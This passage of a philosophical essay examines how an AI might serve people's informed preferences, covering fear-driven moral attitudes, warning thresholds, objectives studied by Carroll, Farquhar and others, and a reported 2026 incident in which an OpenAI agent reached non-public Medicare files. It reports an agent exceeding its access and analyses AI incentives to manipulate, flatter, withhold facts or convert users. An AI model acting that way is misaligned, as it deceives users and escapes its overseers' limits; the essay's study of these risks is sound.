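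Most of this does little to weaken the point about curation. Buchanan and Powell say that their optimism about moral progress requires only a flexible capacity for moral response, which need not be an adaptation. The resident may become less generous when frightened, whether she inherited that tendency or learned it from her parents.

Clarke points out that a water flea's form can change only during a short period, after which it is fixed for life. He thinks exclusive morality is better described as something that can switch on and off throughout a person's life. In *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress*, an earlier version of the theory, Buchanan and Powell (2016) refer to threat cues "detected during development". If a frightening childhood fixes a person's attitudes, giving her accurate figures at fifty may change what she believes about refugees without changing what she thinks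 she owes them. A month of alarming articles wouldn't change her attitudes much either. The book's examples of wartime propaganda suggest that adults do respond, but how much they respond is a separate question from whether the theory is right about children.

Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, accepts the link between danger and exclusion but argues that it undermines Buchanan and Powell's optimism. The places that most need inclusive attitudes are those with the most violence and poverty, where, according to the theory, such attitudes can't take hold. Buchanan and Powell were replying to "evolutionary conservatives", who think human nature limits how far moral concern can spread. Sauer concludes that the conservatives are right about the places where inclusive attitudes are most needed.

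He suggests relying less on empathy. Reducing people's disgust towards a group may do as much as increasing their sympathy for it, and good institutions can secure cooperation whatever people feel. A council could follow this advice by guaranteeing extra school places and putting a caretaker on the site day and night, so that the plan depended less on residents' generosity. The advice is sensible, but frightened residents may still vote against paying for the caretaker.

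Neither critic tests whether perceived threat causes exclusive attitudes. Buchanan and Powell cite several kinds of evidence that it does:

- Corey Fincher and Randy Thornhill found that cultures with more infectious disease tend to show stronger loyalty to the in-group and more xenophobia. Places with more disease may also be poorer and have weaker public services, so the correlation alone can't show that disease is responsible.
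- Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in different societies play a game in which one player proposes how to split some money with a stranger, who can refuse and leave both with nothing. People from societies with developed markets were much more likely to treat the stranger fairly. This is evidence that moral behaviour varies with institutions, but the comparison was between kinds of economy, not levels of danger.
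- Xenophobic and racist behaviour tends to increase in severe economic downturns, and outbreaks of deadly disease tend to make people favour harsh treatment of immigrants. These cases are closer to the theory, though downturns and epidemics change much else as well.

They also cite a 2006 review by Blake Riek and colleagues of research on perceived threat and attitudes to other groups. If the two are correlated, either could cause the other, because people who already dislike a group may be more willing to call it threatening. Buchanan and Powell argue that moral progress and safer conditions cause each other, which would make the correlations even harder to interpret.

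Buchanan and Powell give no effect sizes, so the council can't use their account to predict whether correcting a false belief about danger would change residents' attitudes a lot or hardly at all. The theory is also difficult to refute. If people in a safe region have exclusive attitudes, Buchanan and Powell can say that old norms have outlasted the dangers that produced them, as they say of the honour culture of the American South. They ask whether any single observation could falsify the theory and reply that falsifiability is no longer the gold standard. That may be acceptable for a broad account of history, but it is too lax for a claim that might guide an AI used by millions of people.

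The link between perceived threat and exclusive attitudes is plausible enough for a designer to take seriously, but Buchanan and Powell's evidence doesn't establish its size. An experiment could help by giving randomly chosen participants accurate figures about a group and measuring their moral attitudes then and several months later. Xu and colleagues found small effects from warnings about raw milk and other things people consume. A warning about people might have a larger effect, or a smaller one if most participants had already made up their minds.

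### Three attitudes an AI could serve

Suppose the council's AI has to act on residents' moral attitudes and knows that fear may have affected those attitudes. It could act on the attitudes residents have now, those they would have if they were safe, or those they would have if their beliefs about danger were accurate.

| The AI goes by | If the danger is imaginary | If the danger is real | What it must know about the danger |
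|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudes as they are | It acts on any false alarm people believe | It responds if people have noticed | Nothing |
| Attitudes in safety | It ignores the false alarm | It may ignore the danger too | Nothing |
| Attitudes under accurate beliefs | It ignores the false alarm | It responds to the actual danger | How great the danger is |

An advantage of using residents' current attitudes is that nobody has to decide whether they are right to be afraid. But if a misleading set of articles frightened a resident, the AI would be acting on the articles as much as on her values.

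Buchanan and Powell's theory is about when inclusive attitudes flourish, not when they are correct. It therefore doesn't establish that attitudes formed in safety are better, though they may look better to someone who thinks fear brings out the worst in people. Buchanan and Powell add that greater inclusion isn't always better, even on a liberal view, and that a good theory must also respect people's special ties to those close to them. Attitudes formed in safety could also be disastrous in an emergency. People who have never faced an epidemic may see no reason for quarantine, and a village about to face one shouldn't have to follow their views.

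A designer could fix this by asking what the safe resident would advise her endangered self to do, much as Railton has a fully informed person advise her less informed self. The adviser would be calm and still take the danger into account, but she would have to know how great it was. The AI would then need the same information it needs to work out people's attitudes under accurate beliefs.

Accurate beliefs are the best of the three options, since they allow people to be generous when they are safe and careful when they aren't. They also give the most power to whoever reports the danger, because someone has to estimate the danger before anyone can apply the standard. The AI can proceed with the other two options without an estimate.

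The resident's own experience won't help much, because the dangers that frighten people most are often rare or far away. Suppose she knew ten towns that had housed refugees. If 5% of such towns had serious trouble, there would be about a 60% chance that none of her ten did. If 20% had trouble, the chance would still be about 11%. She would need data from many more towns to tell the two rates apart reliably. Official statistics could provide that data, if she saw them.

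### When should the assistant warn her?

Even with a perfect estimate, the assistant would need a rule for deciding which dangers to warn her about, because it can't list every possible one in four paragraphs.

Decision theory offers a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger. If the assistant stays silent, the expected cost is pM. If it warns her, the expected cost is (1 − p)F. It should warn her when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as

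p > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the assistant should warn the user whenever the probability of danger is above 10%. The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad. These thresholds assume that a warning prevents the harm completely. If it prevents only half the harm, the missed danger counts for half as much, and the 10% threshold rises to about 18%.

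To use the rule, the assistant has to decide whose harms to count. Suppose a missed danger would do 9 units of harm to the town. A false alarm would do 1 unit of harm to the town, which would lose rent for the barracks, and 8 to the refugees, who would spend another winter in tents. If w is the weight given to the refugees' interests relative to the town's, then F = 1 + 8w.

| Weight given to the refugees | Cost of a false alarm | Warn when the chance of danger exceeds |
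|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
| A quarter | 3 | 25% |
| Full | 9 | 50% |

Because w is a moral attitude, no fact about the barracks can determine it. The council asked residents for their informed views partly to find out what w should be, but the assistant needs a value for w before it can decide how to inform them.

The assistant could try to respect residents by using the weight each one gives the refugees. Suppose the chance of danger is 25%, and the assistant knows this. One resident gives the refugees a weight of 0.2, so her threshold for a warning is about 22% and she gets one. Her neighbour gives them 0.3, so his threshold is about 27% and he doesn't. Suppose also that Buchanan and Powell are right, and each monthly warning lowers a person's weight by 0.05 while each month without one raises it by 0.05. After four months, the resident gives the refugees no weight at all. After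 fourteen, her neighbour gives them full weight. The two end up at opposite extremes even though they began with similar weights and the assistant applied the same rule and the same correct estimate to both.

The rule also counts no harm from a correct warning, which favors the town. Even if the site is dangerous, most of the two hundred refugees would have done nothing wrong, and they would still spend the winter in tents. If the assistant counts that loss whether or not the danger is real, the threshold at full weight rises from 50% to 90%. Choosing between these two versions of the rule is another moral decision.

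An assistant could give her the probability and leave the decision to her. This would be better for the dangers it mentions, since she could decide for herself how much weight to give a 25% risk. But the assistant would still have to choose which dangers to mention and what to count as danger. A figure that includes every stolen bicycle will be much higher than one that covers only violent crime.

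### Reassurance can mislead too

An assistant designed to encourage inclusive attitudes could succeed by leaving out real dangers to keep people calm, because, as Sauer notes, harsh conditions may not make people exclusive if they don't notice them. Its users might become kinder, but they would also be less well informed, and some of them could get hurt. The refugees could also get hurt if one of the omitted reports described faulty wiring in the barracks.

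In the example where the refugees' interests receive no weight, a false alarm about a 5% danger does 0.5 units more expected harm than silence. Silence about a 30% danger does 2 units more than a warning, which makes it four times as bad a mistake. If the refugees' interests receive full weight, then under the simple rule the false alarm does 8.1 units more expected harm than silence, and silence about the 30% danger is the right choice. So whether alarm or reassurance does more harm depends on the probabilities and on the same disputed weight.

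AI models can also tone down bad news when nobody has asked them to reassure anyone, as Alessa and colleagues found with older models.

Buchanan and Powell want to prevent perceptions of harsh conditions "where more favorable circumstances now prevail", so their advice applies only where the fear is mistaken and doesn't support false reassurance. They also say they have avoided suggesting that an elite should guide humanity towards moral progress. Buchanan's later book does argue that people could, in principle, shape their moralities by changing their environments. A government could do this by reducing crime. An AI could produce some of the same attitudes far more easily by showing people fewer crime reports, but only reducing crime would make them safer.

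It can still be acceptable to choose facts in order to make people more inclusive. The abolitionists chose their drawings for that purpose, but the suffering they drew was real and typical of the trade, and someone who went on to learn everything about slave ships would hardly have become less opposed to them. A reassuring article about the town forty miles away should meet the same requirement. If the next ten articles would make the resident anxious again and the assistant leaves them out, her calm is no better informed than panic would have been.

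### When the danger comes from AI itself

The resident could telephone another town to ask about refugee housing, but she has fewer people to ask about an incident inside an AI company, because the company may be the only one that knows it happened. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) reached non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports the public announcement.

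| Date in 2026, Australian time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent reached the files |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI had recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff saw the email |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learned of the incident |
| 24 September | The government told the public |

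Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, a day before the internal record. OpenAI therefore knew for about a month before it told the government. The news then took nine more days to reach the Prime Minister's office, so OpenAI wasn't responsible for the whole delay.

Suppose an Australian council had asked its residents on 1 September whether an AI agent should handle applications for refugee housing. The breach would have been relevant to their answers, but they could not have learned about it from any newspaper, library or rival chatbot. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company hadn't sent its email.

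ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Waiting for more evidence means setting a high threshold for a warning, which reduces the risk of a false alarm but leaves people uninformed for longer if the danger is real. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had since learned it was better to inform people even with partial information, which implies a lower threshold. Companies in this position have a reason to prefer a high threshold, because a false alarm would embarrass them, while much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on other people.

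In November, Infobae reported that the Australian government had accepted a review's recommendations, including mandatory reporting of such incidents. The government's statement gave no deadlines or penalties and didn't define when a model counts as out of control. Someone will have to decide how likely and how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

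## Can a training objective be written that does not reward the AI for shaping preferences?

Developers train an AI by adjusting it until it scores well on a measure called its training objective. If frightened users give higher scores, training will tend to produce an assistant that frightens people. The obvious remedy is an objective that doesn't reward the AI for changing people's preferences. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compared eight candidates in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and found problems with all of them.

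### A model of people who change

Reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it, normally assumes that people's evaluations stay the same. When the AI takes an action a in a situation s and a new situation s′ follows, a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step.

Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes anything about her that affects how she would score a step. The reward function becomes R(s, a, s′; θ), so two people, or one person at two times, can score the same step differently. The AI's action also affects the next θ, so the transition function, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), gives the probability of each combination of new situation and new cognitive state. They call this model a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

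For the resident, s is the state of the council's plan, a is the evening's choice of articles, and θ is what she believes, wants and feels when she sits down to read. Because θ includes beliefs, an article that changes only her estimate of the danger still changes θ. Carroll and colleagues agree that it is odd to call this a change in what she values, and they would prefer to model beliefs separately. But the methods developers use to learn what people want don't separate beliefs from values. A resident who misjudges the danger and one who dislikes foreigners could give the council's plan the same scores.

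When θ can change, somebody has to decide which value of θ to use for scoring. This is easy if one policy (a rule for choosing actions) scores best under every cognitive state the person could reach. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" if no such policy exists.

### Converting Bob

In the paper's main example, an AI can leave a man called Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him the theories, he believes them at the next step. If it later leaves him alone, he returns to his old self. The paper gives the full numbers for a second example with the same mathematics.

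| Who is scoring | AI leaves Bob alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | 10 | −100 |
| Bob once converted | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI maximizes real-time reward, so that Bob scores each step using the preferences he has at that moment. Over two steps, leaving him alone gives a total reward of 20, and converting him gives −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, leaving him alone gives 30, and converting him gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. The AI therefore converts him whenever it plans for more than two steps, even though he would have objected strongly beforehand.

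The result doesn't depend much on these particular numbers. Carroll and colleagues prove it for a class of cases with two cognitive states and a change that can't be undone. If the person's average score per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, the change is worthwhile over a long enough horizon, because a one-time loss at the start matters less as the steps add up.

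The argument that the AI was right to convert Bob because he is much happier afterward assumes that a score of 100 means the same before and after the conversion. In another of their examples, a person scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After the AI influences her, she scores them at 25 and 20. She prefers to be left alone in both states, but an AI that maximizes real-time reward influences her at every step but the last, because she scores everything higher once she has been influenced. Similarly, an AI could keep residents alarmed if alarm made them more grateful for every answer they got.

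### Eight objectives

Let r(t, θ) be the score that someone in cognitive state θ would give to step t. The objectives differ mainly in whose θ they use.

| Objective | What the AI maximizes | What it does to Bob, if he starts unconverted |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The sum of r(t, θ), with θ as it is at each step | Converts him if the horizon exceeds two steps |
| Final reward | The same sum, with θ as it is at the end | Converts him, even over a single step |
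| Initial reward | The same sum, with θ as it was at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Natural-shifts reward | The same sum, with θ as it would have been at each step without the AI | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the course of θ as it would have been without the AI | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The score for the next step only | Leaves him alone |
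| Privileged reward | The sum of r(t, θ*), where the designer picks θ* in advance | Depends on θ* |
| Unambiguous desirability | No single sum; every θ the person could reach must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Leaves him alone |

Recommender systems trained on clicks maximize something close to real-time reward. This reward counts how satisfied the resident is at each moment and gives no weight to whether she is informed, which is a flaw if the target is her informed preferences.

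Final reward ignores what the person thought earlier, though it looks better because people usually know more after a month of reading than before it. The AI can convert Bob in one step because the comparison is between converted Bob's 100 and unconverted Bob's 10. If the council's AI were scored on residents' verdict after they read its briefing, it would be maximizing final reward, and it would score well by writing whatever briefing won their approval.

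Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this objective, because raters compare answers after reading them. They point to flattery and hiding information as likely results. This is a plausible explanation for known faults in language models, but Carroll and colleagues didn't train a model to test it, and the objective matches real training only under simplifying assumptions.

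An AI that uses initial reward gets no reward for making the resident easier to please. It also gets none for teaching her anything she didn't already want to know, so an informed-preference target would be limited to the facts she had on the first evening. If Bob starts out as a believer, the AI keeps him one, which Carroll and colleagues call lock-in. Initial reward doesn't even guarantee that the AI leaves people as they are. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet. The AI pushes him into becoming one, and he comes to hate the life. He would now give each step −10, but the AI still does well because its reward is based on his original scores.

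Natural-shifts reward accounts for how people change anyway by using the opinions the resident would have had that evening if the AI didn't exist. Those opinions could be badly informed, and the AI gets no credit for improving on them. This reward also gives the wrong result in Derek's case, because if the AI didn't exist, he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

Constrained real-time reward forbids all influence, and informing someone is a form of influence. If the article about the town forty miles away would change the resident's mind, an AI under this constraint couldn't show it to her. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, the AI can do nothing.

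Myopic reward removes the benefit of changing someone slowly, but it still favors influence that raises the reward immediately. Clickbait is the standard example, because people click now and trust the system less later. A longer horizon would account for that loss of trust, which is one reason YouTube explored the idea, but it would also reward slower kinds of influence. It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. If it picks each video by how long it expects the whole session to last, and engineers keep retraining it on the results, it can end up with the same policy as a system that plans ahead. The same could happen with an assistant that chose each article by how likely the resident was to renew her subscription.

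Carroll and colleagues designed the last objective to permit influence that everyone concerned would welcome. A policy qualifies if, for every θ the person could reach, its expected total score is at least as high as inaction's. The AI then picks a qualifying policy that no other qualifying policy improves on for one θ without being worse for another. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI could persuade Taylor either way. Every possible Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the objective lets the AI encourage either career.

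This is a good safeguard against a manipulative assistant, but it gives a veto to every version of the resident, including those whose preferences rest on a mistake. If she could become so frightened that she would rather not hear how things went elsewhere, the AI can't tell her, even though an informed-preference standard exists largely to overrule preferences like that one.

These examples are all small and hand-built, so they prove that each objective can fail but not that it usually will. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose evaluations count.

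### Who picks the privileged state?

Privileged reward comes closest to an informed-preference standard. The designer chooses one cognitive state, θ*, and scores everything by it. If θ* is the state the resident would be in with all the relevant facts, the objective is an informed-preference target. Carroll and colleagues put coherent extrapolated volition in this class, along with methods that try to correct people's scores for known biases.

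They say there is nothing wrong with this objective if the designer picks a θ* that leads to good behaviour. Picking one is difficult. Developers could try to infer the scores an unbiased, informed person would give from those of actual people, but this requires an accurate model of human error, which nobody has. Or they could put an actual person into the ideal state and ask for her scores, but this is impossible if the ideal is full information.

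The scores alone don't show which state is better. Diana is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. It does so anyway, and afterwards she feels energetic and is glad of the nudges. Her scores are the same as Bob's. Most people would side with Diana after the nudges and with Bob before his conversion, but a formula that uses only the scores must treat them alike. The resident's scores could also be the same whether the AI showed her accurate articles or a feed of rumours, as long as she disliked the idea beforehand and approved afterwards.

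Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that this argument relies partly on how much the model leaves out. For informed preferences, the model could add whether beliefs are true, and converted Bob's are false. A designer could then score every step as the person would if her beliefs were correct, an option Carroll and colleagues mention. This would distinguish a resident who has learned something from one who has come to believe a false rumour. But it is still a privileged objective, and somebody has to supply the correct beliefs.

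Even a well-chosen θ* doesn't guarantee that the AI will inform anyone. Suppose the resident, if fully informed, would want the barracks to open and would value this at 10, and the council will do whatever her actual letter says. There is a 60% chance that she writes in favour after balanced reading, and a 90% chance if she reads only reassuring articles. The AI expects 6 from informing her fairly and 9 from misleading her, so it misleads her to satisfy her own informed preference.

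This changes if her informed self also minds being misled. If fair treatment is worth v to her, the AI informs her fairly when 6 + v > 9, or v > 3. An informed-preference target therefore has to count how the AI treats people as well as what they get in the end. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that maximizing by θ* can move the actual person away from θ*.

### What would she have thought without the AI?

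Natural-shifts reward, constrained reward and unambiguous desirability all compare what happens with the AI to what would happen without it. They represent the AI's absence by an inaction policy, under which it does nothing at every step. The course that a person's cognitive state, θ, takes under this policy is the no-AI baseline. The AI influences her, in this sense, if it changes the probabilities of the courses θ could take.

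Doing nothing is easy to define for a chess program but harder to define for an assistant that supplies most of the resident's news. It could mean that the assistant refuses to answer, that she uses a search engine instead, or that nobody has ever built such assistants, and she might end up with different opinions in each case. Even in their small clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues had to decide what the recommender does by default. They chose ordinary news and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. They also advise more caution about influence in settings where inaction is especially hard to define.

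The baseline becomes harder to estimate as more of the people around her use AI. Suppose her assistant makes her 10 points more worried about the barracks. Without it, she would rely on neighbours and a local paper, but they use similar assistants and pass on 60% of the same slant. The baseline is then 6 points too high, and only 4 points of her assistant's influence show up in a comparison. If the neighbours and the paper passed on all of the slant, none of the influence would show up. A limit on influence would become easier to meet as the influence spread.

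As a baseline, a designer could use the opinions the user held before she had the assistant. Those opinions are free of the assistant's slant, but they don't reflect anything that has happened since, including whatever other towns have learned about housing refugees.

### Ignoring the path through her mind

An AI might not need an accurate baseline if the aim is only to remove its reason for changing people. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) takes this approach. It divides the world into a robust part, which the AI may freely try to change, and a "delicate" part, which is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's political beliefs might be delicate.

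Let a be the action the AI is considering and ā a default action. The AI estimates the total reward it would get if it took action a while the delicate part developed as it would have under ā. The estimate therefore excludes any reward the AI could get by changing the delicate part.

In their example, a robot is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the person's position is treated as delicate, the robot calculates as though the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, however, the robot takes the short path, because the objective doesn't stop it from responding to changes it had no reason to cause.

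Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to specify how the delicate part would have developed. The designer can simulate a trustworthy default policy, use a rule of thumb for how people's opinions normally change, or assume that opinions don't change. All three remove the incentive, even if they are inaccurate, as long as the assumed development doesn't depend on what the AI does.

That condition could fail in the resident's town. If the designer keeps updating her assumed opinions based on her neighbours' opinions, and the same AI informs the neighbours, the AI can change the assumed opinions by changing what the neighbours think.

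Experiments also can't measure the exact effect once more than one step is involved. A council could observe a month in which the assistant sends alarming articles or a month in which it doesn't, but not one in which everything else responds to the articles while the resident's opinions develop as if she had never read them. Designers have to calculate the effect in a simulation, which requires extra assumptions about how people work.

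Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on simulated recommender systems with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. All three versions of the method reduced the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. The method removes the system's incentive to change preferences, but showing people articles can still change them as a side effect. Some drift therefore remained, and preferences drifted somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random.

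Such an objective is therefore safe only if the delicate part is what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable", meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because most people can think critically and are influenced in many directions. That is much less reassuring when one assistant supplies most of the influences. The invented assistant that matched its articles to the resident's level of concern had no incentive to change her, but it still moved her concern to 0.5 wherever it began. Farquhar and colleagues similarly warn that the content a user finds most interesting may also happen to be radicalizing.

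An informed-preference target adds another difficulty, because informing someone means changing her beliefs. If beliefs are delicate, the assistant gets no reward for informing the resident, just as the robot gets none for pushing. The designer could treat her beliefs about facts as robust and her moral attitudes as delicate. This might work for rents, but for danger, the facts about the refugees may change her view of what the town owes them, so the designer would have to decide whether the AI may affect her factual beliefs or her moral attitudes. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what is delicate a complicated ethical decision.

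### Endorsement from the final state

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes limiting an AI's influence on preferences instead of trying to remove it. The paper treats preference change as normal and often good. Its proposed AI estimates what would be best for a person's well-being and pursues it within five constraints. The paper's model represents beliefs and preferences separately, so it suits informed preferences better than a model with a single cognitive state. It also separates the AI's actions from the way designers have it present information, though for an assistant that chooses its own wording and order, presenting information is itself an action.

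One constraint, reflective endorsement, requires that the person, looking back from her final preference state, not be too dissatisfied with what happened. Converted Bob would easily meet it. On its own, this constraint has the same flaw as final reward, because the AI can satisfy it by changing the person so that she approves. Whether the proposal works depends on the other four constraints.

Inner coherence limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. It gives Bob little protection, because a thorough conversion could leave him with less inner conflict than before. Empowerment requires the AI to keep a person's options open, and the requirement is stronger when the AI is less certain of what she wants. This helps while the resident is undecided. But once months of selected reading have settled her views, the AI becomes more certain of what she wants and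 the requirement weakens.

Bounded influence is more useful. It limits how far the resident's expected preferences under the AI can be from those under a baseline policy, both at each step and summed over all steps. If the limits were tight enough, an AI couldn't turn a welcoming resident into a hostile one, but a small shift could still reverse the position she takes in her letter if she was nearly undecided. The formula also compares averages. If the assistant tossed a coin to decide whether to alarm or reassure her by the same amount, her expected preference wouldn't move, though her actual preference would. Comparing the whole range of outcomes, as Carroll and colleagues do, would fix this.

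The designer chooses the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They accept that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's existing preferences reflect something harmful, such as discrimination. A resident who learned as a child to dislike foreigners may be an example.

Epistemic integrity does the most to stop an AI from manufacturing the final state. It requires that the expected error in the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences not increase. Kanwal and Tran cite their earlier finding that correcting students' mistaken beliefs about learning changed which kinds of teaching the students preferred. The constraint would stop an assistant from winning the resident's approval by making her overestimate the danger. But it doesn't require the error to fall, so an assistant could omit the article about the other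 town and leave her as mistaken as before.

It can also permit selective reporting that does change the resident's mind. In the example of the hundred refugee sites, 30 of them dangerous, the curator's reports moved her estimate of danger from 30% at every site to 50% at 60 sites and zero at the rest. Kanwal and Tran suggest the Brier score as one measure of error. It squares the gap between a probability and the truth (1 for a dangerous site, 0 for a safe one). Averaged over the hundred sites, her error was 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21 before she read anything. Afterwards it fell to 0.6 × 0.5² + 0.4 × 0² = 0.15.

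Her beliefs became more accurate on average, so the curator met the constraint while using the reports to change her side at 60 sites. A stricter rule could apply the constraint separately to the 70 safe sites, where her average error rose from 0.09 to about 0.11. To use that rule, somebody would have to know, without relying on the curator's reports, which sites were safe.

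## Can the standard be restated so that it no longer depends on the AI's selection?

Every training objective discussed so far needs someone outside the AI to supply correct beliefs or a baseline. The council could instead change the standard, either by redefining "informed" or by giving up preferences as the target. There are six main ways to do this, and the resident's letter is a good test for each.

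### Tie the standard to the facts

The simplest fix is to adopt the factual reading of "informed", which defines the resident's informed preference as what she would want if she knew the relevant facts, whoever reported them. The AI's briefing then has no special authority, and the council can correct it with evidence from any source.

But the council still has to find out what she would want. She can't say, because she doesn't know the facts, so someone has to predict her answer. An AI is an obvious candidate. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta et al., July 2026) tested language models on a much easier version of this task.

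The study recruited 430 people in the UK and used the answers of the 391 who completed the survey on time. The survey covered universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. On each topic, people gave their stance on a five-point scale, read three comments from a Reddit debating forum, gave their stance again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. This produced 1,173 pairs of before-and-after stances. Six language models then simulated each participant. Each model received the person's demographic details, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and starting stance, plus the same three comments, and predicted the final stance and the ranking.

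| Model | Average difference (person minus model) | Average size of error | Agreement with people's rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.12 | 0.90 | −0.04 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The middle columns are in points on the five-point scale. In the last column, 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

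Only Llama had a statistically significant bias in one direction, but a model with little overall bias can still be wrong about individuals, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-5-Mini, for example, had the smallest bias but the second-largest errors about individuals. All six models predicted too many neutral answers, and they predicted more frequent but smaller changes of stance than people actually made. None could accurately predict which comments people would find convincing.

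The models' predictions also depended heavily on being given each participant's starting stance. When the models had to infer it from the other personal details, all six got the spread of starting stances wrong, and their predictions of the final stances were then systematically off too. Many participants didn't change their stance at all, so the starting stance was often the correct prediction.

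The council could tell its AI the resident's present stance, but a month of her assistant's articles helped to produce that stance. In its prediction, the AI would have to remove the assistant's influence as well as add the missing facts. To pick those facts out of forty articles, it would also need some idea of which ones would persuade her, and the models couldn't do this with three comments.

The resident's case is probably harder in other ways. Pohl and colleagues avoided topics so close to people's identity that people wouldn't change their minds, and none of the three topics they used was about danger from other people. The models may also have seen the Reddit comments in training, which would have made them look more accurate than they are. Newer models may do better, although the more recent or more capable of these six didn't always make smaller errors.

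Even a perfect score on this test wouldn't show that a model can predict informed preferences. The test measures what people do after reading three comments, whereas an informed preference also requires good reasoning. A model whose answers shift more readily than people's do could predict people badly and still be closer to what a careful reasoner would conclude. Nobody can check this, because there are no fully informed residents to compare the model with.

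The best reply is to ask the resident for a rule instead of predicting her verdict. The council could ask whether she would support the plan if 5% of comparable towns had had serious trouble, then repeat the question for 20% and 50%. If she says yes only to 5%, the council needs only a reliable figure for the true rate to know her answer. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, discuss questions of this kind, which ask people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. They consider such questions a real but partial improvement on ordinary feedback, because people's existing beliefs can distort their answers. A frightened resident may say no to 5% because she doesn't believe it, or because fear has already changed her view of what the town owes strangers. The questions also multiply quickly. Ten facts that could each be true or false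 make 1,024 combinations, so the method suits decisions that depend on two or three facts.

### Ask several curators

The council could avoid relying on anyone's prediction by counting only preferences that stay the same whoever selects the facts. It might ask a refugee charity, a residents' association and a local newspaper to prepare separate briefings. If the resident would oppose the plan after reading any one of the briefings, no single curator is responsible for her opposition.

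This works well if the curators' gaps are unrelated. Suppose each briefing has a 30% chance of missing an article that would change her mind. All three will then miss it 2.7% of the time. If all three organisations search with the same assistant and miss whatever it misses, there is a 30% chance that her preference will look stable only because every briefing left out that article.

The curators also have to be competent, and somebody has to certify that they are. If the council admits only those who accept its own account of the refugee programme, they may agree because of how it chose them. If it admits anyone, a single curator who spreads rumours can make almost any preference unstable. Adding curators also makes a preference less likely to survive. If each has a 10% chance of changing the resident's mind, her preference has a 73% chance of surviving three curators but only a 35% chance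 of surviving ten.

The council could judge competence by track record. Each candidate curator would forecast how many refugee sites will have serious trouble next year, and the council would drop those whose forecasts were far off. People who disagree completely about what the town owes the refugees could accept this test. But the test measures only what a curator knows. A curator could correctly forecast trouble at 5% of sites and still fill its briefing with alarming reports, so the council would have to check the briefings as well.

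Often no preference will be stable. Franklin and colleagues note that people who face an unfamiliar conflict between their values often resolve it inconsistently, depending on their circumstances, the people around them and how someone presents the issue. The instability may therefore come from the resident rather than from a fault in the briefings. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a person may find two options incomparable, so that she has no complete ranking for an AI to discover. In their view, a good assistant helps her make as informed a choice as she can and stays neutral about the result, without pretending to know which option is better.

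That is good advice for the resident's assistant, but the council still has to open the barracks or leave them shut. If it treats unstable preferences as no preference and does nothing, the barracks stay empty, which is what one side wanted. It would be fairer to hold an ordinary vote and admit that the result shows what residents chose with the information they had.

### Judge how the preference came about

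Someone might think that the council should stop worrying about what the resident would want with other facts, and ask whether the preference she has is really her own. The philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991 that this depends on the preference's history. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire:

1. She didn't resist the desire's development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention.
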